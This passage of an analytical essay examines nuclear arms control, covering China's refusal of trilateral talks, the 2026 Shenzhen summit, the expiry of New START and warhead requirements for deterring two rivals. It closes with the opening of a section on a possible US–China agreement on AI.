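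Leaving would also have harmed the country that left. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over the testing country's own people, and public anger about it had helped to bring the treaty about. An American exit would probably also have led the Soviet Union to resume atmospheric tests. In 1961 it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever, and the United States had good reason to want no more such tests. French and Chinese tests added to the fallout but did not make further American or Soviet fallout any more acceptable.

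France and China eventually followed the ban without joining it. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground, and the court held that its public statements were legally binding. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more. Both countries could give up atmospheric tests with little sacrifice because underground testing met most of their needs. The parties had been able to stay in the treaty for the same reason.

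The treaty lasted partly because it restricted its parties so little. It greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race or the spread of nuclear weapons. India, a party, exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 without breaking the treaty, because the test was underground. A treaty that leaves its parties free to do nearly everything they want is easy to keep, so survival alone is a poor measure of success.

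### What separated the survivor from the others?

A party has a reason to leave a treaty when the banned weapon would help it much more than the best permitted alternative, and when that advantage is worth more to it than its partners' continued restraint. An outsider's growth strengthens that reason if it makes the banned weapon itself more valuable to the party.

| Treaty | What a party wanted in response to outsiders | Did the treaty allow it? | What happened |
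|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Reliable, improved nuclear weapons | Yes, using underground tests | No party left |
| London, 1930 | More destroyers | Yes, under Article 21 | Ran to its expiry, but Japan would not renew it |
| London, 1936 | Larger battleships | Yes, under Article 25 | Parties raised the limit, then war intervened |
| ABM, 1972 | A national missile defense | No, without Russia's consent | United States left |

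Of these treaties, the test ban left its parties the best alternative to what it prohibited. They could still test underground, which gave them enough freedom that the treaty did not need an escalator clause. The naval treaties needed a way to loosen their limits because they put tighter restrictions on the ships a party wanted for use against an outsider. The parties could change the ABM Treaty only by agreement, and Russia had little reason to agree to a defense that might one day weaken its own deterrent.

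The treaties also differed in what the partners offered one another. In 1963 each superpower badly wanted the other to stop testing in the atmosphere, and still did when China became a nuclear power. By 2001 Washington no longer feared a Russian missile defense, so even a modest outside threat could outweigh the treaty's benefits. In 1938 the United States had little to fear from British or French battleships and would have been content with no limit at all, while France still wanted one because of Germany.

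An escalator clause can therefore keep a treaty in force while its parties still want something from one another, but each use loosens the limit. The clause works best when the parties can see what the outsider is building, as they could with the European submarines in 1936. In 1938 Japan kept its shipbuilding secret, so the parties had to choose a new limit without knowing what Japan was building, and they settled on the size of ship that the Americans wanted to build.

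## Why has China refused three-way nuclear arms talks, and what changed in 2026?

When a state outside a treaty grows more powerful, the parties can try to bring it in instead of loosening their own limits. Britain tried this with France and Italy in 1930 and 1931, and failed. The United States has tried it with China since 2019, but China has refused every proposal to negotiate limits on its nuclear forces. In November 2026 China agreed to a dialogue with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks, but the three countries set no limits on their arsenals.

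### The refusals

Shortly after withdrawing the United States from the INF Treaty in 2019, Trump called for a new nuclear pact that both Russia and China would sign, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That May, China's foreign ministry had already ruled out three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia.

In June 2020 American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna. China had turned down an invitation, and the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty chairs beside Chinese flags. Fu Cong, the Chinese arms control chief who had warned against new American missiles in Asia, replied in July that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen. The United States then had more than ten times as many warheads as China.

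The Biden administration tried two-way talks with China. Officials met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such discussions in nearly five years, according to *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, a Newsweek analysis (Feng, 2026). In July 2024 China suspended the talks because the United States had sold more weapons to Taiwan. A Chinese official said Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for them.

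Trump proposed three-way talks again in his second term. In August 2025, after he said he wanted to discuss "denuclearization" with Russia and China, the Chinese foreign ministry called China's participation neither reasonable nor realistic. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball.

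China refused again on February 23, in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Experts quoted in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) saw little chance of a change in the short term. One of them, Thomas Countryman, said there were plenty of good ideas but none of the three powers was actively working toward a negotiation.

### China's stated reasons

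The February speech, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026), is the fullest recent statement of China's position. Shen said that China's arsenal was "by no means at the same level" as the largest ones, so asking China to join trilateral talks was "not fair, reasonable or realistic."

The US military stockpile still has about six warheads for every Chinese one, although the gap has narrowed a lot since Fu spoke in 2020. This inequality alone is a poor reason to refuse to negotiate, because a treaty can set unequal limits, as the naval treaty of 1930 did. It is a better reason to reject particular terms, such as a freeze or equal percentage cuts. China also accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament when it joined the NPT in 1992.

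The argument that the country with the most weapons must cut first also depends on which weapons one counts. China has far more INF-range missiles than the United States, so it would have to cut first in this class. Yet in the same speech Shen criticized "a certain country" for deploying land-based intermediate-range missiles abroad, and he did not offer to limit China's own. He clearly meant the United States and launchers such as the Typhon.

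China's second reason is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it has made since its first nuclear test in 1964. Shen said that disarmament was "not a mere game of numbers" and that a mutual promise of no first use would reduce the danger more directly. If the United States doubted China's word, he said, the nuclear powers could write the promise into a binding treaty. Russia and China have had such a mutual promise since 1994.

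A treaty would not remove the American doubt, because inspectors cannot verify intentions the way they can count missiles. Even if China is sincere, the United States has reason to reject the offer, because it relies on the possibility of using nuclear weapons first to reassure allies such as Japan and South Korea, which face large conventional forces.

China's promise of no first use also doesn't explain why it rejects limits. A country that would only retaliate needs enough weapons to survive an attack and get through the enemy's defenses. If it has them, it can accept a cap more easily than a country that also wants nuclear weapons for other purposes. The promise does explain part of the dispute over what to discuss, since Washington wants to start with how many weapons China has and Beijing wants to start with American policy.

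China's third reason is that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special duty to cut first. Shen asked them to continue making "drastic and substantive reductions" to create the conditions for others to join. This position has some international support. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly agreed that the states with the most important arsenals bore a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament.

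But the two largest nuclear powers have already cut their combined stockpiles by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. In 1982 China told the UN that it would join in once they had stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. They later cut by far more than half, and China did not join, though it can fairly reply that they never stopped improving their weapons. Its more recent demand for "drastic" cuts contains no number, so China can decide for itself whether anyone has met it. Fu set a definite condition in 2020, but he said himself that it was impossible to meet.

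Chinese officials repeated this position shortly before the Shenzhen summit. On October 16, 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, Sputnik reported. The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Mao's words "at this stage" leave room for a later change of policy, but neither official said what would prompt one.

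### Reasons China does not give

China may also be refusing talks because its nuclear force is still growing. Sean King, a consultant whom Feng interviewed, said, "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer." A limit agreed now could make China's nuclear inferiority permanent.

The terms matter a lot. In the earlier example, the two parties had 100 weapons each in year 12 and the outsider had 54. Without a limit, the outsider would have 108 in year 17.

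| Limit offered in year 12 | Each party may have | The outsider may have | Weapons the outsider gives up by year 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current numbers | 100 | 54 | 54 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 50 | 27 | 81 |
| Equal cap at the outsider's level | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Equal cap at the parties' level | 100 | 100 | 8 |

The outsider would give up the same growth under a freeze as under an equal cap at 54, but only the equal cap would give it parity, which is roughly what Fu asked for. Under an equal cap at 100, it would give up almost no growth, but each party would face 200 weapons instead of 154 if it had to deter both of the others. There may be no cap that all three would accept in year 12, even if they all want to avoid a race.

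China probably also wants to keep the locations of its weapons secret. Suppose the outsider has 54 weapons and needs 20 to survive a first strike. It could lose 34 and still have enough, while a party with 100 weapons and the same need could lose 80. If inspections revealed the weapons' locations to an attacker, the smaller force would be in more danger. This helps explain why China resists the declarations and inspections that the United States and Russia accepted for decades.

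The argument has become weaker as China's force has grown. In 2021 researchers found three large fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite images, so China can no longer hide where those silos are, although it can hide which of them contain missiles. Some measures, such as the missile launch notifications that China and Russia already exchange, would also reveal very little.

China has also benefited from American–Russian arms control, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. The INF Treaty is a clear case, and New START also limited the two largest arsenals while it was in force. Joining talks would have required concessions from China in return for few new limits on the other two countries. This reason for refusing became much weaker when New START expired.

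Chinese leaders also distrust American motives. Feng writes that they see calls for arms control as an attempt to hold back China's military modernization. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* reports that China has long wanted the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side could fully prevent the other from retaliating. Trump's planned Golden Dome, a missile defense with interceptors in space, suggests that the United States does not accept mutual vulnerability, and the plan gives China a reason to build more missiles.

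Mistaken beliefs on both sides may matter as much as strategy. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. If so, talks could be useful even if they set no limits on weapons, because each government could explain what it is building and why.

Feng's own, more cynical explanation is that China uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to get concessions on other subjects. The 2024 suspension over Taiwan fits this well, as does a $14 billion package of arms for Taiwan that was still awaiting Trump's approval in November 2026. But the suspension also fits the simpler explanation that China cares more about Taiwan than about arms control. Both explanations imply that nuclear talks with China will break down whenever the wider relationship does.

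### Is refusal still reasonable?

The White House now argues that any binding limit has to include China because its nuclear force is growing so fast. China has about 620 warheads, more than twice as many as in 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang, 2026). Washington and Moscow could treat China as a minor complication when it had a few hundred warheads.

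The growth also makes some of China's own statements hard to accept. Shen said China had exercised "the utmost restraint" and kept its forces at the minimum it needed. A country's minimum can rise if its rivals build better defenses or more accurate weapons, so doubling an arsenal does not prove him wrong. But China has not explained what its minimum is or where the expansion will stop. In July 2026 it fired a missile into the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s and the second in two years. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that the test drew attention to continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its force.

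This is a good argument for China to discuss its plans, but a weaker one for it to accept an American limit. The United States has not publicly offered China a comparable concession in return, such as a limit on missile defense or a large cut in warheads. Washington also weakened its case for limits on China in early 2026 when, as Kimball notes, Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing New START's main limits after the treaty expired.

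A US allegation that China carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 has made matters worse. The alleged explosion, equivalent to ten tons of TNT, would be tiny for a nuclear weapon but would still violate the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. China denies it, and Shen accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

China was willing to discuss this dispute and other nuclear weapons issues with the United States while publicly refusing arms control talks. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that the administration had been quietly discussing the alleged test and China's arsenal with Beijing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported in October that the United States had considered mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons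 laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

The governments described the summit differently before it began. After a call between Rubio and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, the State Department said both had agreed that leaders' talks were important for advancing "goals such as denuclearization," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese FM had 'positive' call with Marco Rubio, discuss trilateral talks*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on November 10 that the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said China did not intend to raise nuclear disarmament.

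Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text of their joint statement, which has four points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

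In the declaration's fourth point, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on arsenals and did not promise to negotiate any. They gave no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

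Xi's own remarks differed slightly from China's usual position. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), he called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons and for ways to communicate in a crisis. But he did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, an omission that the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out.

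The omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Xi was hosting a summit about friendship among great powers, so he had a reason to avoid a demand aimed at his guests. Li had made the demand at the UN only a month earlier. Trump also told Fox News on the morning of the summit that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. If he was right, China was still asking for American cuts in private.

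The cut of 2,000 warheads that Trump described would leave the United States with roughly 1,700 in its military stockpile, nearly three times China's present total. That is a much smaller demand than Fu's in 2020, when he wanted the United States to come down to China's level, and it could be the beginning of a bargain. But Trump gave the figure on television while paraphrasing a conversation, and no Chinese official has confirmed it.

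### A first step or an old promise?

Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity and its result "useful but woefully insufficient." He points out that the three countries had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, along with Britain and France. That time they also declared a desire to work toward disarmament, which the Shenzhen text does not mention. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine weeks after the 2022 statement.

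The promise of a dialogue was not new either. The same five countries have discussed nuclear policy through the P5 process since 2010, and Kimball finds that it has produced no tangible results on arms control. Officials had met through it in New York six weeks before Shenzhen. Kimball would like all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces first, but as the example shows, a freeze is among the offers that a growing outsider has most reason to refuse.

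Some analysts were more hopeful before the summit. Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, argued that the leaders could not settle warhead numbers in a one-day meeting but could agree on principles and direct experts to begin negotiating. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published by NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, advised modest expectations. It said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to start talks, would be a significant outcome.

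The summit met about half of that standard. It brought the presidents together, which the P5 process had never done, and they made a commitment, but they published no instructions to their officials. NTI had also suggested practical steps, including having the United States and China notify each other before missile tests, better crisis communications, and a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration includes none of these, though Xi spoke in favor of crisis communications. Wang Yi called the meeting a landmark in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026), but he was praising his own government's diplomacy.

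Russian officials lowered expectations further. On November 20 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, Kommersant reported. He said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects the presidents had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru.

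The two statements are compatible, because governments can discuss risks without negotiating limits. But they suggest that Moscow did not see the declaration as the start of arms control talks, so China was not the only obstacle.

In 2026 China became willing to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia at the highest level, after suspending even two-way talks with the United States in 2024. The change is real, but it required little of China. China would probably have accepted such a vague promise whether it wanted arms control or only wanted good relations with Trump and the prestige of hosting. A better test would be whether China agrees to a small concession, such as notifying the United States before missile tests, and keeps to it after the next arms sale to Taiwan.

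### When does an outsider have reason to join?

A growing power outside a treaty has reason to accept limits if its rivals will limit themselves only when it does, and if it values their restraint more than the weapons it would give up and the secrets it would reveal. If its rivals will limit themselves anyway, it can benefit without accepting limits itself, as China did under the INF Treaty. If they will build more whatever it does, it also gains nothing by joining. The United States would therefore have to convince China that it will build more if China refuses and stop if China agrees.

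The end of New START made the first part more believable, because no treaty now prevents an American build-up. The second part is harder to make believable to China, because the United States has left the ABM and INF treaties and has shown no willingness to limit Golden Dome.

China's willingness to accept limits also depends on timing. It joined the negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty while it was still testing, carried out its last announced test in July 1996, and signed the treaty that September, once it had completed the tests it thought it needed. China might likewise accept a cap on its nuclear forces once it has built most of the force it wants. Waiting would therefore make an agreement easier to reach but less valuable to the United States, because the cap would do little to reduce China's force.

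Some experts think the three countries could find enough common ground earlier. Kühn (2020) edited a study of trilateral arms control with one author from each country. All three found reasons why their own country would benefit, and they agreed that the three governments should start engaging at once. The study appeared before most of China's recent nuclear buildup and before the war in Ukraine, when conditions were easier. But its argument did not require China to accept a cap immediately. Launch notices and crisis lines would let China keep building weapons and would reveal little about where they are, so these measures are much more likely than a numerical limit in the next few years.

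## Could the United States and Russia keep limits while China's arsenal grows?

After New START expired on February 5, 2026, American officials cited China's growing arsenal as one reason for rejecting President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. Whether that growth had made a two-party limit unworkable depends largely on what the United States wants its nuclear weapons to do.

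### What New START limited

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. Each party could have at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Strategic weapons are those with the range to reach the other party's homeland. A third limit, of 800, also counted launchers that were not in use. This limit made it harder for either party to expand its deployed force suddenly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

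The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. It did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons. Both countries kept many spare warheads that they could later "upload," or put back on missiles with room for them.

Each party could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data on their forces twice a year. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the parties used in 2021. To keep limits once the extension ended, they needed either a new treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve, or an informal promise.

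### How it ended

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin blamed American support for Ukraine but said Russia would stay within the limits. He also said that any future talks had to take account of British and French weapons, as Moscow had demanded in the INF talks of the early 1980s. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table that has since been updated, lists about 515 British and French warheads. Russia, like the United States, therefore faced rival arsenals outside the treaty, and together they were nearly as large as China's.

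In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap, on 540 launchers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes a State Department report from January 2025. The department could not confirm that Russia had obeyed the warhead limit throughout 2024 and thought it might have gone slightly over at times, but had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

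Putin's one-year offer, made in September 2025, covered the numerical limits but did not restore inspections or data exchanges. Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea. But on the day the treaty expired, he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty." The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's "breakout growth," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

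### Was China the reason?

American officials named China much more openly than they had in the INF withdrawal notice. DiNanno said that New START's limits were "no longer relevant in 2026" because one nuclear power was expanding rapidly and another was developing weapons the treaty did not cover. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider 2026), which defends Trump's decision, quotes another official explanation, which was that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have been binding only itself, and that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers.

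But Trump had told The New York Times in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese." If he meant it, China's absence alone would not have kept him from making a deal. He also disliked New START, which President Obama had negotiated, and his officials called it a bad deal.

The timing of New START's expiry is weak evidence of China's influence because the treaty's terms fixed the date. The war in Ukraine had more effect on what could replace it. In June 2023 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to discuss a successor without preconditions, but Russia refused while the United States was supporting Ukraine. Even when relations were much better, New START had taken a year to negotiate. In September 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Peskov, complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks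 Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*), but Russia had turned them down when there was still time.

In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, instead blamed the treaty's expiry on an American wish to use spare warhead capacity. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but many Americans who supported letting the treaty expire did want to use that capacity because of China.

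The war therefore explains why the treaty lost its inspections and had no successor. China's growing arsenal, together with distrust of Russia and Trump's opinion of the treaty, better explains why Washington refused the one-year offer. If China's arsenal had not been growing, Trump might well have accepted the offer, but there would still have been no binding treaty in 2026.

### How large are the three arsenals?

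No government publishes a full, current count of its warheads. The table uses estimates by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues from February 2026 for the United States (*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*), March for Russia and July for China. The military stockpile includes stored warheads but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| | Military stockpile | Deployed strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
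| United States | 3,700 | 1,670 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| China | 620 | about 34 |

The American and Russian deployed figures exceed 1,550 mainly because the researchers count all the weapons at bomber bases. In March, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, gave Congress a Russian total of about 4,600, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think 4,400 is more likely. China's deployed figure is very uncertain, but China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from its missiles.

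China's launchers have grown faster than its warheads. It now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either the United States or Russia. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, and it is adding 30 for liquid-fuel ones. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the new silos hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of loading on that scale in commercial satellite images.

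In December 2025 the Pentagon repeated its projection that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 that year. To reach 1,000, it would have to speed up sharply, adding 95 a year to get there by the start of 2030 or 76 a year to get there by the end. This is possible, since many of its new silos are still empty.

Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, use a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. The Pentagon published that number in 2022 but has left it out of its last three reports. Kristensen and colleagues consider the projection feasible but think China would need to produce more material for warheads, since its present stocks are enough for roughly 1,000.

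Past American forecasts of China's arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it had far fewer. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to at least double within a decade. By the Pentagon's count, it had nearly doubled within two years.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force according to who they thought their main adversary was. On this reading, the force is growing because that adversary is now the United States, not necessarily because China wants equality with it. A larger American force could then lead to a larger Chinese one.

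### The dispute over deterring two rivals

When the United States negotiated New START, its planners treated China as a "lesser-included" case, according to *To Deter and Assure*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They assumed that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China.

The Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body set up by Congress, rejected this assumption in October 2023. It found that the planned American force would have to change in size, composition or both to deter Russia and China together between 2027 and 2035, partly because China's growing arsenal would give the United States more targets to cover. Weaver and Woolf (2024) address the same problem in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control*, and Weaver concludes that the United States may need more than 1,550 deployed warheads.

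Supporters of a larger force also worry about what the United States would have left after a nuclear war with one rival. The Bulwark's *Is the United States Ready for the Next Nuclear Era?* argues that the United States must be able to absorb a first strike, retaliate against the attacker and still have enough in reserve to deter the other power. A force that could absorb a Russian strike and retaliate might still be too small if it left the United States unable to deter China. Kroenig and Marine call two-party arms control "structurally inadequate" now that there is a third large nuclear power.

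Opponents answer that deterrence depends on what the United States could do after an attack, not on how the size of its arsenal compares with its rivals'. In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) argue that the existing force is enough because a weapon that can survive an attack and destroy a valuable target in Russia can usually do the same in China. Sullivan had similarly said that June that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than its competitors combined.

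The dispute is mainly about targets. A country that plans to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons needs more warheads when the enemy builds more launchers, but one that plans only to retaliate against bases, industry or cities does not, because the number of those targets depends little on the size of the enemy's arsenal.

### What China's silos do to the requirement

Silos make the difference easy to calculate. Suppose American planners aim two warheads at each silo, in case the first fails or misses. For comparison, suppose they consider 150 warheads enough for retaliation against China. This figure is only an illustration, but whatever number they chose would stay the same in every row.

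| China's silos | Warheads to cover the silos | Share of the 1,550 cap | Warheads for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 older silos, before 2020 | 36 | 2% | 150 |
| Older silos plus 100 loaded new ones | 236 | 15% | 150 |
| All 368 old and new silos | 736 | 47% | 150 |
| 300 more than today | 1,336 | 86% | 150 |

Before 2020, American planners could target China's silos with 36 warheads and had 1,514 left for Russia and all other targets. They would now need a cap of 2,250 warheads to keep those 1,514 and target all 368 Chinese silos. They would need far fewer if they could tell which silos held missiles, but China can hide this, so each new silo, even an empty one, would require two more American warheads.

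A second rival does increase the number of warheads the United States might need for retaliation. If Russia and China attacked together, it might want 150 warheads for each, or 300 in all. It has roughly 970 on submarines. If half of those were at sea and survived, it would have about 485, without counting land-based missiles or bombers. More Chinese missiles would not make submarines at sea easier to find. The added missiles could threaten American silos, but Russia already has enough warheads to do that alone.

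The 300 warheads would have to survive, reach their targets and cause enough damage to deter both governments, and people can reasonably disagree about how much damage is enough. If planners doubled the requirement to 600, they would need more warheads at sea, but not necessarily a cap above 1,550. The requirement would still not change when China dug another silo.

Targeting the silos would also leave much of China's force intact. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* lists 132 truck-mounted intercontinental launchers with about 188 warheads, and another 72 warheads for submarines. Even a perfect strike on every silo could leave China with up to 260 warheads. If China had already fired its silo-based missiles, the American warheads would hit empty silos. Targeting silos would therefore be most useful in a first strike, and that would give China a strong reason to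 launch early in a crisis.

Supporters can fairly reply that destroying some of an attacker's missiles could save many American lives. They also have a moral argument. American policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, even in retaliation. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) calls this ban a "hidden driver" of the need for a large arsenal and suggests reconsidering the ban. Many people would prefer a larger arsenal aimed at silos to a smaller one aimed at cities, if those were the only choices.

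Planners could instead target army bases, naval ports and arms factories, without adding two warheads for each Chinese silo. Striking these targets would still kill many civilians, but so would the fallout from hundreds of explosions at silo fields.

The argument about limited nuclear war is harder to answer for those who think the present force is enough. China might use a few regional weapons in a war over Taiwan, and it might not believe a threat to destroy its industry in response. But New START did not limit shorter-range weapons, so the United States could have built more of them while keeping the treaty.

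### What have Washington and Moscow done since expiry?

At first, both governments suggested they would hold back. Foreign Minister Lavrov said on February 11 that Russia would keep its forces steady if the United States did. DiNanno said the United States would expand only "if directed by the President." In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to observe the limits for six months, with no inspections or agreed definitions. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said he knew of no such agreement.

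The United States and Russia could each deploy more warheads without building new missiles. Loading them would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60%, but the 810 strategic warheads they now estimate are in storage would allow an increase of only about 45%. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, although some are not for long-range weapons. Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that deployed forces could double within a few years.

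There are signs that the United States is preparing to use this capacity. On March 3 it tested a Minuteman III land-based missile with two warheads, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). Under New START, it had kept only one warhead on each of these missiles. The Navy could also reopen the four missile tubes it disabled on each of its ballistic missile submarines, which Lewis thinks would be fairly easy. One test does not show that the Air Force has put extra warheads on missiles in service, and the Navy could load more on its submarines without outsiders noticing.

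The administration has also turned to weapons that New START did not cover. In September the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported on plans for shorter-range nuclear weapons.

In May, Russia carried out its first known successful test of the new Sarmat heavy missile since 2022. The Sarmat is more than eight years late and the American replacement for the Minuteman III is at least four, so a race in new missiles would start slowly, while uploading more warheads onto existing missiles would be much faster.

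The two governments have not begun talks on a replacement. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals under present conditions. The Arms Control Association reported in December that negotiations had still not begun.

### At what size would a two-party limit fail?

For planners who want to cover China's silos, the New START cap was already too low before it expired. If they could spare a quarter of the 1,550 warheads for this task, they would run short once China had more than 194 silos. China passed that number in the early 2020s, with far fewer than 1,000 warheads. It could worsen the shortage by building more silos without deploying another warhead, because planners would have to cover empty silos too.

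For those who rely on retaliation to deter attack, no particular Chinese total would make the cap fail. They would need to reconsider the cap if China or Russia learned to find American submarines at sea or built defenses that could stop many incoming warheads. If a defense stopped half of them, the United States would have to launch 300 to land 150. Either change could happen whether China had 600 warheads or 1,500.

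A two-party limit would also become more useful to the United States as China's arsenal grew, because it would keep Russia's capped. Without one, Russia could deploy about 810 more warheads from storage, more than China's entire stockpile and about twice what the Pentagon expects China to add by 2030. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate two days before the treaty expired that facing China's buildup and a rapid Russian deployment of stored warheads at the same time would harm American security.

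The limit was therefore still workable at China's present size. The United States would have risked little by accepting Putin's offer for a year, because it would have kept its reserve warheads and could have deployed them if China's force grew faster than expected. The lack of inspections was a better reason to refuse than China's growth, but refusing did not restore inspections.

A binding treaty for another ten years would have been harder to defend, because China may pass 1,000 warheads during that time and a future president might want to target its silos. An escalator clause could have let both parties raise their caps as China deployed more warheads. But Russia would have had the same right, so raising the cap to 2,250 to target 350 new Chinese silos could have left Americans facing 700 more Russian warheads.

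## What might a US–China bargain on AI limit?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and in November their presidents talked about keeping AI under human control. Some AI executives and researchers want much more, from slower development to a ban on large training runs. In general, the more a bargain restricts the two countries, the more an outside state or firm could undermine it.

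### What the two governments have agreed

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said that month's trade talks included the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

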